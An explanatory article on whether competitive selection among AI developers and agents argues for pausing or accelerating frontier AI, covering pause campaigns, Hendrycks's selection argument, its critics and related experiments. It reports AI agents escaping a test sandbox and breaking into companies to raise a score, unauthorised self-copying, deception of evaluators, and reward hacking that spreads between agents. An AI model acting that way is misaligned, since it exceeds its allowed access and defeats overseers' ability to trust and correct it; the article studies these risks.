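# Arguments from long-run selection for pausing or accelerating frontier AI

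## The debate over AI speed and where selection enters it

Arguments from long-run selection are about how fast people should build advanced artificial intelligence. They start from the claim that when many parties compete over many rounds, those best at gaining and keeping resources come to make up more and more of the field, whether or not anybody wanted that outcome. Some people fear that AI will intensify this process until companies, governments and AI systems have given up most of what makes life worth living in order to keep up. Some of them conclude that AI development should slow down until institutions can restrain the competition, while others conclude that it should speed up so that one careful developer can get far enough ahead to end the competition.

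Both conclusions are part of a larger public dispute about the speed of AI, in which most people argue about accidents, misuse, jobs and China rather than selection.

### Terms and companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but is now far behind it. In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that executives from all five met President Trump at the end of September, along with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. American developers worry most about Chinese rivals. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*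 describes them as closing the gap.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent might be given a programming task, write and test the code overnight, and fix its own mistakes. A chatbot that answers one question barely fits this definition.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or users intend. Those intentions need not be good, so a system that helps a fraudster exactly as the fraudster wishes is aligned with the fraudster.

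A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI, by one developer or by many under an agreement. Participants in the debate often prefer a milder word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Under the broad definition above, pacing is still a mild form of pause.

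### Calls to stop and calls to hurry

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter published on 22 March, was the first call for a pause to reach a wide public. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, but no lab paused. Later in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement acknowledging that AI carries a risk of extinction. Meanwhile effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, was gaining followers in Silicon Valley.

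On 22 October 2025 the institute launched its second large campaign, a narrower one, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted the prohibition to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. They ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Almost 65,000 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter that month, and the number later passed 134,000.

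In 2026 similar calls began to come from inside the companies. Anthropic asked in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and within days OpenAI called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies in order to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

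The list began with 1,171 names, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed, with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google. The signatories' seniority matters more than their number, since they included the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

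Huang soon responded, telling an audience in September that companies should fix unsafe products but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary because customers would refuse to use misaligned agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) presents both views in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. China dismissed the pacing proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. At the White House meeting, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the government's terms more bluntly, as telling companies to press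 ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The two camps do not divide this neatly. The essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defends pacing with the slogan that slow AI is smooth AI and smooth AI is fast AI. Some advocates of restraint, meanwhile, find pacing far too weak. In November Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold and let labs keep selling access to their existing models. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who wants dangerous AI development stopped soon, writes that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little, and that there is little risk that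 a society which stopped would fail to start again.

### Risk from one system and risk from selection

Nearly all of these calls rest on worries about what a particular AI system might do or help someone do. Amodei names loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. The July break-ins are an example of loss of control. Many agents took part, but they all came from one developer, and investigators could ask what went wrong with them. Loss of control and misuse are both single-system risks in this sense, even when the system is a thousand copies of one model.

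A pause would help by giving safety research more time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that this research is slow and that at each stage developers need long enough to make sure the next generation of systems will not escape them. If they run out of time at any stage, they fail. Competition makes it harder to take that time. *Pacing the Frontier* states that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk.

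Suppose safety research succeeds completely, so that every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, and nobody uses one to commit a crime. Two freight companies compete. One has a person review each contract its AI agents negotiate, and it pays its drivers above the going rate. The other lets its agents bid, hire and reinvest without review. The second company quotes a price in seconds and undercuts the first, so customers move to it. The first company's owners can copy their rival or watch their business shrink, and new companies imitate the ones that survive. Eventually hardly any freight company employs reviewers or pays well, even though no system has malfunctioned. The second company's owners may even have preferred a world in which everyone kept human reviewers, but they could not count on the others to do so.

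This is the selection risk. Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants persist or multiply more than others and pass on their traits. In the example, the population is companies, the trait is a way of doing business, and companies pass it on by imitation. The same argument can be made about armies that do or do not wait for a human officer's decision, and about AI agents themselves. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would come to favour AIs over humans. The institute's signatories came close to this argument the same year when they asked whether humanity should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

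The example depends on the definition of alignment. On the ordinary definition, an aligned agent follows its makers' or users' intentions, so competitive pressure on its owner directly shapes how it acts. If "aligned" instead meant "devoted to the good of everyone", aligned agents might refuse to join a ruinous competition, or might negotiate a way out of it for their owners. A critic can also object that centuries of competition have not emptied the world of value, largely because laws on wages, safety and working hours have limited the harm it can do. Those who worry about selection mostly accept this, but they doubt that such laws will keep up with AI agents, or that any comparable law exists between states.

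The purpose of a pause depends on which of the two risks it is meant to address. Alignment research can reduce loss of control, but it does not help the freight companies, whose agents were already aligned. Scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe and controllable, satisfying the first condition in the 2025 statement, without any reduction in the selection risk. Someone who wants a pause because of selection wants time to build institutions that can bind competitors. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. Lawmakers and diplomats have less need of powerful models to study, so his objection has less force against the selection argument, although it is fair to ask how well anyone can write rules for agents that do not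 yet exist.

The same distinction applies to Zuckerberg's reply, which is itself a claim about selection. He argues that customers will pick the agents that do what they ask, and that labs making other kinds will lose business. This has some force against worries about loss of control for products on sale, but much less for systems still inside a lab. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, when no customer could reject them. The reply doesn't answer the freight example at all, because the customers there got what they asked for.

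### One power or many

Whether selection can run unchecked depends on whether anyone is in a position to check it. Two terms describe the possibilities.

In a multipolar world, several independent powers compete and none can overrule the rest. Ten independent grocers on a high street are a small version of this. Suppose all ten would like to close on Sundays, but none has the authority to make the others shut. If one opens, it takes the others' Sunday trade, and soon all ten are open, working longer hours for about the same income.

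A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that this power can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain. If the ten grocers moved into a shopping centre whose landlord wrote the opening hours into every lease, the landlord could give them all their Sundays back with one clause, but could also make them all stay open until midnight, and they would have nowhere to appeal.

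The comparison makes a singleton look more benign than it would be, since a tenant can leave a shopping centre and a landlord must obey the courts. It is also too narrow, because a singleton could be a state, an alliance, an AI or an agreement that its members can enforce, as well as a single ruler. If the ten grocers signed a contract to close on Sundays, with fines large enough to stop them breaking it, they would form a small singleton for opening hours while still competing on everything else.

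### One premise and opposite policies

People who accept the selection argument agree that unchecked competition erodes what people value, but some use this premise to argue for pausing frontier AI and others to argue for accelerating it.

One answer is to slow down. If the danger is competition among AI agents, companies and states, every year of delay gives governments another year to write and enforce rules that would contain it. Slowing down works only if rivals do it together, or at least if the careful ones can go first without losing everything.

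Another answer is to consolidate decisive power in one actor or alliance. On this view, nobody can regulate a race from within it, so a developer with good intentions should win it and then set the rules for everyone. Amodei's position partly overlaps with this one. He holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also says that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster" than others can build the unsafe kind. He concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

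The remaining answer is to let competition run. Some of its defenders reject the premise. Others accept at least part of it but fear the remedies more. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Carlsmith, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, worries that many international schemes for doing so would concentrate power. One OpenAI employee signed *Pacing the Frontier* while hoping for a multipolar galaxy with many superintelligences, because he feared the future might otherwise collapse into a single dangerous or dreary form. People with these fears can agree with every step of the freight example and still prefer competition to central control.

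## When AI agents are subject to natural selection

In the freight example, customers chose between companies, and the business practices that attracted them spread. Whether something similar will happen to AI agents depends on how people make, copy and replace them. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in a population, none of which refers to genes or living things. The members must differ, their successors must tend to resemble them, and some kinds must leave more successors than others because of those differences.

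### What AI agents differ in and how they pass it on

AI agents differ because companies build them on models from several developers and give them different instructions, tools and limits. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught breaking it. Two such agents are different variants even if they are copies of the same model.

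AI agents can inherit traits in more ways than living things do. The simplest is copying a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which produces an exact duplicate. Developers also fine-tune models, meaning they train an existing model a little further on their own examples, so the new model keeps most of the old one's traits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing them, and finds that members of a family resemble one another significantly. Traits can also spread by imitation, without any copying of weights, as when one company sees another's agents doing well and sets up its own the same way. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which gave up Internet Explorer and built its successor, Edge, on the technology beneath Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into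 its main rival.

An AI agent's success means how many copies of it are running and how much computing power they have. Users, employers and developers currently determine both, but an agent that could copy itself onto new machines would partly determine its own success.

It is hard to say whether the competing individuals are models, whole agents with their instructions and memories, or the companies that run them. A million running copies of one model look like a million individuals, but a flaw in their shared weights can make them all fail together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) builds a mathematical model of AI reproduction around such shared failures. If only a few models compete, a lawsuit or a botched training run may matter more than any trait, so selection becomes a poor way to predict which one wins.

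### The Price equation and a 48-round takeover

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, gives the change in the average of any trait from one round to the next. In words, the change is the sum of a selection part and a transmission part. The selection part is large when agents with more of the trait also leave more successors. The transmission part covers any systematic difference between agents and their own successors, for instance because owners retrain the copies. In symbols, adapted from Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*:

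Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(f × Δz) / f̄

Here z is how much of the trait an agent has, f is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. E is also an average, and Δz is the change in the trait from an agent to its successors. The equation is true of any population by definition, so people disagree only about the numbers to put in.

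Suppose that 99% of agents are careful and 1% are grasping. In each round, a careful agent turns into 1.5 agents on average and a grasping agent into 1.65. Let z be 1 for a grasping agent and 0 for a careful one, so that z̄ is the grasping share. If copies are exact, Δz is zero and only the selection part remains. The average growth factor f̄ is 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 1.65 = 1.5015, and the covariance of f and z is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.001485. Dividing the covariance by f̄ gives about 0.001, so the grasping share rises from 1% to about 1.1% in one round.

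Suppose a population starts with one grasping agent for every 99 careful ones, and in each round the grasping agents multiply by 1.65 and the careful ones by 1.5. The ratio of grasping to careful agents then grows by a factor of 1.65 / 1.5 = 1.1 every round. Hardly anyone would notice the first round, when the grasping share rises from 1% to 1.1%. But the share reaches 3% after 12 rounds, 9% after 24, 24% after 36 and 91% after 72. The two types are equal in number when 1.1^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. That takes four years if a round is a month, and 48 years if a round is a year, which is long enough for parliaments to notice and act.

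The careful agents keep multiplying in this example, but their share of the population shrinks. This matters when all the agents draw on the same customers or computing power. Making the grasping type a hundred times rarer at the start gives little protection, since it would then need about 97 rounds instead of 48. Halving its advantage to 5% would delay it about as much, and a tax on the grasping type would work this way.

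Nobody has measured these growth factors for real agents, and the example makes the strong assumption that they stay constant. Biologists know many cases of frequency-dependent selection, where a behaviour helps only while it is rare, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) proposes applying the idea to AI agents. A few grasping agents might prosper among trusting partners but do badly once they mostly met one another. The example also leaves out the transmission part. If owners caught and retrained one grasping copy in ten every round, the grasping type would multiply by 1.65 × 0.9 = 1.485, more slowly than the careful type, and its share would shrink.

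### Hendrycks's case, premise by premise

In a 2023 paper, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to predict what future AI agents will be like. He assumes there will be many different agents, because he expects AI to improve step by step and users such as armies and marketing departments to want different things from it. If a single system suddenly outstripped all the others, it would have no rivals and selection could not operate.

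The argument also depends on people handing over control to AI agents, which Hendrycks thinks competition will lead them to do. An owner checks an agent's work at first, finds nothing to correct for months, and drops the checks to save money. The owner's instructions become less detailed, and eventually the agent can access bank accounts and hire and fire people. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't. Hendrycks infers from this that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, whatever designers intend.

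The most contested premise is about which traits selection favours. Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads one's own information at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers then mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. Similarly, an agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will, and should do better over many dealings. The same reasoning applies to agents that deceive their overseers or persuade them not to switch the agents off.

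Animals and people cooperate, so Hendrycks also has to argue that the mechanisms behind cooperation would not protect people from advanced AI. Hendrycks's lecture slides on the paper consider several of these mechanisms. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable agent. Animals also help relatives, but an AI shares very little information with a human. Selection between groups can favour helpfulness inside a group, but AI agents might then favour one another and exclude people.

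Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish because, even if some developers build kind ones, others will build less kind ones that outcompete them. He also says that worldwide coordination could weaken the competition this argument depends on.

The premises about plurality and delegation look much more plausible in late 2026 than in 2023. The premise about selfish traits is weaker, and Hendrycks's own browser example counts against it. People abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow, unstable and open to attack, so competition favoured the product that served its users better. Selfish agents will spread only if whoever decides which agents to copy ends up copying the selfish ones more, and the evidence from lions does not settle whether people will do so.

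### Breeding by people

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection only in a broad sense that includes dog breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for selection in the wild. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that a kennel does too, because dogs differ, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from breeding, and the result is mostly meek and friendly animals. Selection in the wild tends to produce selfishness because nobody chooses which animals breed, but when someone does, the outcome depends on what that person wants. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 outbred its rivals.

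Boudry and Friederich add that AI evolution is a poor match for the textbook process in other ways. Developers constantly borrow ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a design wholesale instead of changing it a little. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal systems much as some people breed fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

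In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal PNAS on evolvable AI, meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They too separate breeding by people from selection in an open ecosystem, but they trust breeding less. Farmers selected cattle and crops for traits that had nothing to do with whether people could control them. Developers select AI for intelligence, and the three scientists expect this to make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They also warn that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the worked example, owners who retrain one grasping copy in ten hold the grasping type back, but a variant that they caught only one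 time in twenty would multiply by about 1.57 a round and take over.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them any harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program only chooses chess moves. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July had open-ended goals and tools, and they were difficult to contain partly because of the persistence that helps an agent finish a hard task. Müller and colleagues say that thousands of users do the selecting for open-weight models, which they call closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry answers this better, noting that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from countless uncoordinated breeders, and that variety among the breeders led the animals to develop in many directions instead of one.

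The two sides exchanged short letters in PNAS that summer. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) stresses that breeders can test only what a system does, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine, but grants that evolution did not produce this ability. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* replies that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. Boudry backs a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably escape anyway, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) asks for measurable thresholds, because regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and wild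 evolution until they can tell when a system has crossed from one to the other.

Most of this dispute is about whether AI agents will become selfish, but in the freight example the agents were obedient and selection acted on their owners. Boudry and Friederich's breeders are in the same position as those owners. A breeder who selects for restraint can lose business to one who selects for profit, and breeders who select for profit can then become more common. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce results nobody in them intended. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, nevertheless thinks that customers will keep AI safe, as they did aviation, where an airline that neglected safety would lose its passengers. That works when customers bear the harm, as passengers do in a crash, but the freight customers did not bear it. The domestication objection therefore weakens Hendrycks's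 forecast of selfish machines much more than it weakens the broader fear that competition will destroy things people value.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen responded in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He asked why an argument with such extreme conclusions had no formal model, when biology and economics have so many. He wanted a model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, so AIs will evolve to please people. Second, people can offer AIs contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do with staff whose effort is hard to observe. If AIs shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them.

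Three years later Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed a model that includes Cowen's first element. Each program in the model designs its own successors, which may look nothing like it, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. That allocation is the program's fitness, so people control reproduction and the model describes domestication. Even so, Harris proves that fitness need not rise over time, because a program that does well now may design poor successors. Long-run outcomes depend on how well a program's whole line of descent does. Fitness does converge on the highest level the programs can reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

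Harris then supposes that a program can win resources both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that the two contributions add up. Selection then favours both. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that an AI which hides its motives from breeders must already be selfish, which makes the argument circular. But Harris's model doesn't require programs to have motives. Selection favours deception if some programs look better to evaluators than they are and evaluators copy what looks good. Boudry maintains that deception lowers an AI's chances, since labs retrain models they catch deceiving. This is true of the deception labs catch, but the model's conclusion still applies to any they miss.

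The model includes no contracts and no communication between AIs, so it meets only part of Cowen's demand. Harris suggests that people could reduce the risk by basing reproduction on objective performance tests instead of human judgement.

### Experiments on spreading traits

Programs in a computer can evolve. In Tierra, a virtual world built by the ecologist Tom Ray, small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program but did not plan what followed. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs that copied themselves faster took over, and then parasites appeared that used other programs to reproduce. Parasites of the parasites evolved later, along with defences against them.

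Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a similar test on modern AI agents. Twenty copies of one model, differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic problems for pay over 25 rounds. Agents with altered copies of profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that heavily fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a second market, which charged for every unit of text and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The agents had no memory and did not know the payment rules, so they could not have been scheming. In a control group with random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much across runs to be statistically significant. The rise suggests that the rewriting may itself have favoured more careful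 instructions. In the terms of the Price equation, transmission may have been pushing accuracy up in the second market while selection pushed it down more strongly.

The experimenters designed that market to meet Lewontin's conditions, and real customers do mind wrong answers. Still, the result shows that a trait the market neither rewards nor penalizes can disappear because it is correlated with one that the market does. In real markets, it may be much harder to predict which traits are correlated.

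Selection can work through imitation instead of bankruptcy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which 512 users ran AI assistants and the less successful users tended to copy the more successful. With moderate selection and a steady supply of new variants, the population stayed near a favoured mix of types and never settled on one. The complete takeover by one type in the 48-round example requires more exact copying than this simulation had.

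*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on whether behaviour passes from one AI agent to another, with 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it got the faulty test to pass, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

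When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped a great deal when the cheat had no label, but when it was labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

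These results complicate Harris's advice to rely on objective tests. Vaid's automatic check involved no human judgement, but it still approved the cheats because one of its tests was wrong. The results also fit Boudry and Friederich's view that developers shape what their systems are like. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks this may partly reflect its training. Nobody was paying Vaid's agents, so the experiment did not test whether such a model would keep its customers when competing with one whose code always appears to pass.

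The experiments establish one part of long-run selection. Behaviour can pass from agent to agent in a single round, far faster than in the 48-round example, and agents copy it more readily when it appears to have succeeded. But no agent gained extra copies or computing power by cheating, and every model kept the same weights throughout. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw.

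The habit did not last well either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated. A trait that mostly fades when a conversation ends cannot build up over dozens of rounds unless something carries it forward, such as a shared memory or the data used to train the next model. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that got into either would do lasting harm.

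## Futures that competition produces and nobody chose

The fear behind the selection arguments concerns lasting traits and the world they would produce over far more rounds than any experiment, including Vaid's, could run. The people who have thought hardest about that world mostly wrote before today's AI agents existed, and they reasoned from history and thought experiments.

### What makes a future evolutionary

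Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future counts as evolutionary if it differs significantly and persistently from the one that the actors who were dominant before the competition began would have deliberately chosen if they could.

An evolutionary future can be good or bad. Suppose the slave-trading empires of 1750 had wanted to keep slavery forever, but competition had ruined them and spread paid labour instead. That would be an evolutionary future, and nearly everyone today would prefer it to the one the empires wanted.

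Assadi treats a compromise as a choice, even if no party would have picked it alone. If one great power wants every factory automated, another wants none, and they settle on half, that outcome counts as chosen because it lies within the range that both would accept in a bargain.

Competition that somebody sets up on purpose does not count either. Governments let businesses compete for customers because they want the results, and people wrote the rules under which politicians compete for votes for the same reason. Assadi contrasts this with competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose. The competition between freight companies could be either kind. If a legislature could require human review of contracts but prefers cheap freight, the country has chosen the freight industry it has. If the legislature wants the rule but is afraid to pass it because foreign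 carriers would take the trade, the outcome is due to competition between countries.

Assadi reserves the term for competition that would continue if humanity avoided extinction in the near future. This excludes cases like nuclear war, even though almost nobody would choose it and no nuclear power feels safe disarming alone. Ignorance is also a separate problem, because governments that coordinated perfectly could still misjudge a policy's consequences and end up with an outcome they never wanted.

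Assadi's definition refers both to what "almost no one" would choose and to what the dominant actors would choose, and these can differ. A future that a few rulers would pick and everyone else would hate seems to count as chosen, because the rulers were dominant. Avoiding an evolutionary future therefore does not guarantee that most people get what they want.

### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food than foraging from the same land, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over territory, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming.

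Most people probably would not have chosen the shift to farming, because early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. Discover's *Early Farmers Were Sicker and Shorter Than Their Forager Ancestors* describes a review of more than 20 studies of ancient skeletons from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, which found that height fell and health worsened as people took up farming. Archaeology's *Don't Give an Inch* (2022) reports a study of 167 European skeletons that allowed for genetic differences and found that average height fell by just over an inch. In some regions, though, people had become smaller before farming arrived, and in others their health later recovered.

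In the meantime, selection favored larger populations, even though individual farmers were, on the whole, in worse health than their forager ancestors. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, puts the number of people at about 5 million 10,000 years ago, when they lived as hunter-gatherers, and about 200 million by the year 1. That is a fortyfold increase over some 8,000 years, or less than 0.05% a year on average, which few generations could have noticed.

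The scientist Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A hungry band that planted seeds may have made a sensible decision that year, but no group in the Stone Age could have weighed farming against foraging for the whole species or enforced its decision.

The example of farming is good evidence that competition can transform the world without anyone's consent, though Assadi presents the military part of the story only as a plausible reading of the genetic evidence. It is much weaker evidence that such changes turn out badly. Farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and if humans had chosen to keep foraging, there might still be only a few million of them. The modern world that many people value is therefore partly a product of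 this kind of competition.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether competition might eventually remove everyone who can enjoy anything. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we have good grounds to trust where evolution will lead because it has already produced minds, language and reason. He offers two scenarios only to undermine that confidence, and does not predict that either will happen.

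The Mindless Outsourcers scenario begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a person's brain. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of these minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone to standardise. An upload can now buy time on a specialist arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life.

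Some uploads would rather do all this themselves, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient than their rivals and disappear over time. The society that remains could be richer and more intricate than ours, and full of structures smarter than any human, but with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects that no one would be left to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

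This argument has several uncertain steps. The most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind, because modules such as arithmetic and language may have to fit each other too closely to be swapped. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains built from neurons. He also assumes that a network of hired modules would not itself be conscious, by analogy with companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for their members. The analogy is not decisive, because a human brain is conscious even though its individual parts presumably are not.

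In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, everyone stays conscious but the activities that make life worth living vanish. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport because a taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Future conditions may favour something else, perhaps intense, repetitive labour that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", and agents who spent time dancing would then lose ground to the rest.

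Such workers need not be miserable. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), an extract from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging their feelings by how we would feel in their place. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the same part of the book, gives reasons why their mood is hard to predict. Employers would probably copy the individuals who liked work, and happiness may or may not make people work harder. Assadi thinks competition could make digital minds either enjoy their work more or fear underperforming more. Selection would favour whichever feeling led to more output. A world of contented drudges would still have lost most of what Bostrom values, but it would be much better than a world of frightened ones, and we cannot tell from the competitive argument alone which to expect.

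### Why modern prosperity may be temporary

One objection is that two centuries of fierce competition have made people richer and freer. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and Bostrom thinks it has done so because of two limits on population growth. The first is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited desires do not fit our present circumstances. If people wanted above all to leave descendants, men would queue to donate to sperm banks, but most have no such wish, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. The second is that human reproduction is slow, since a child takes about 15 years to mature.

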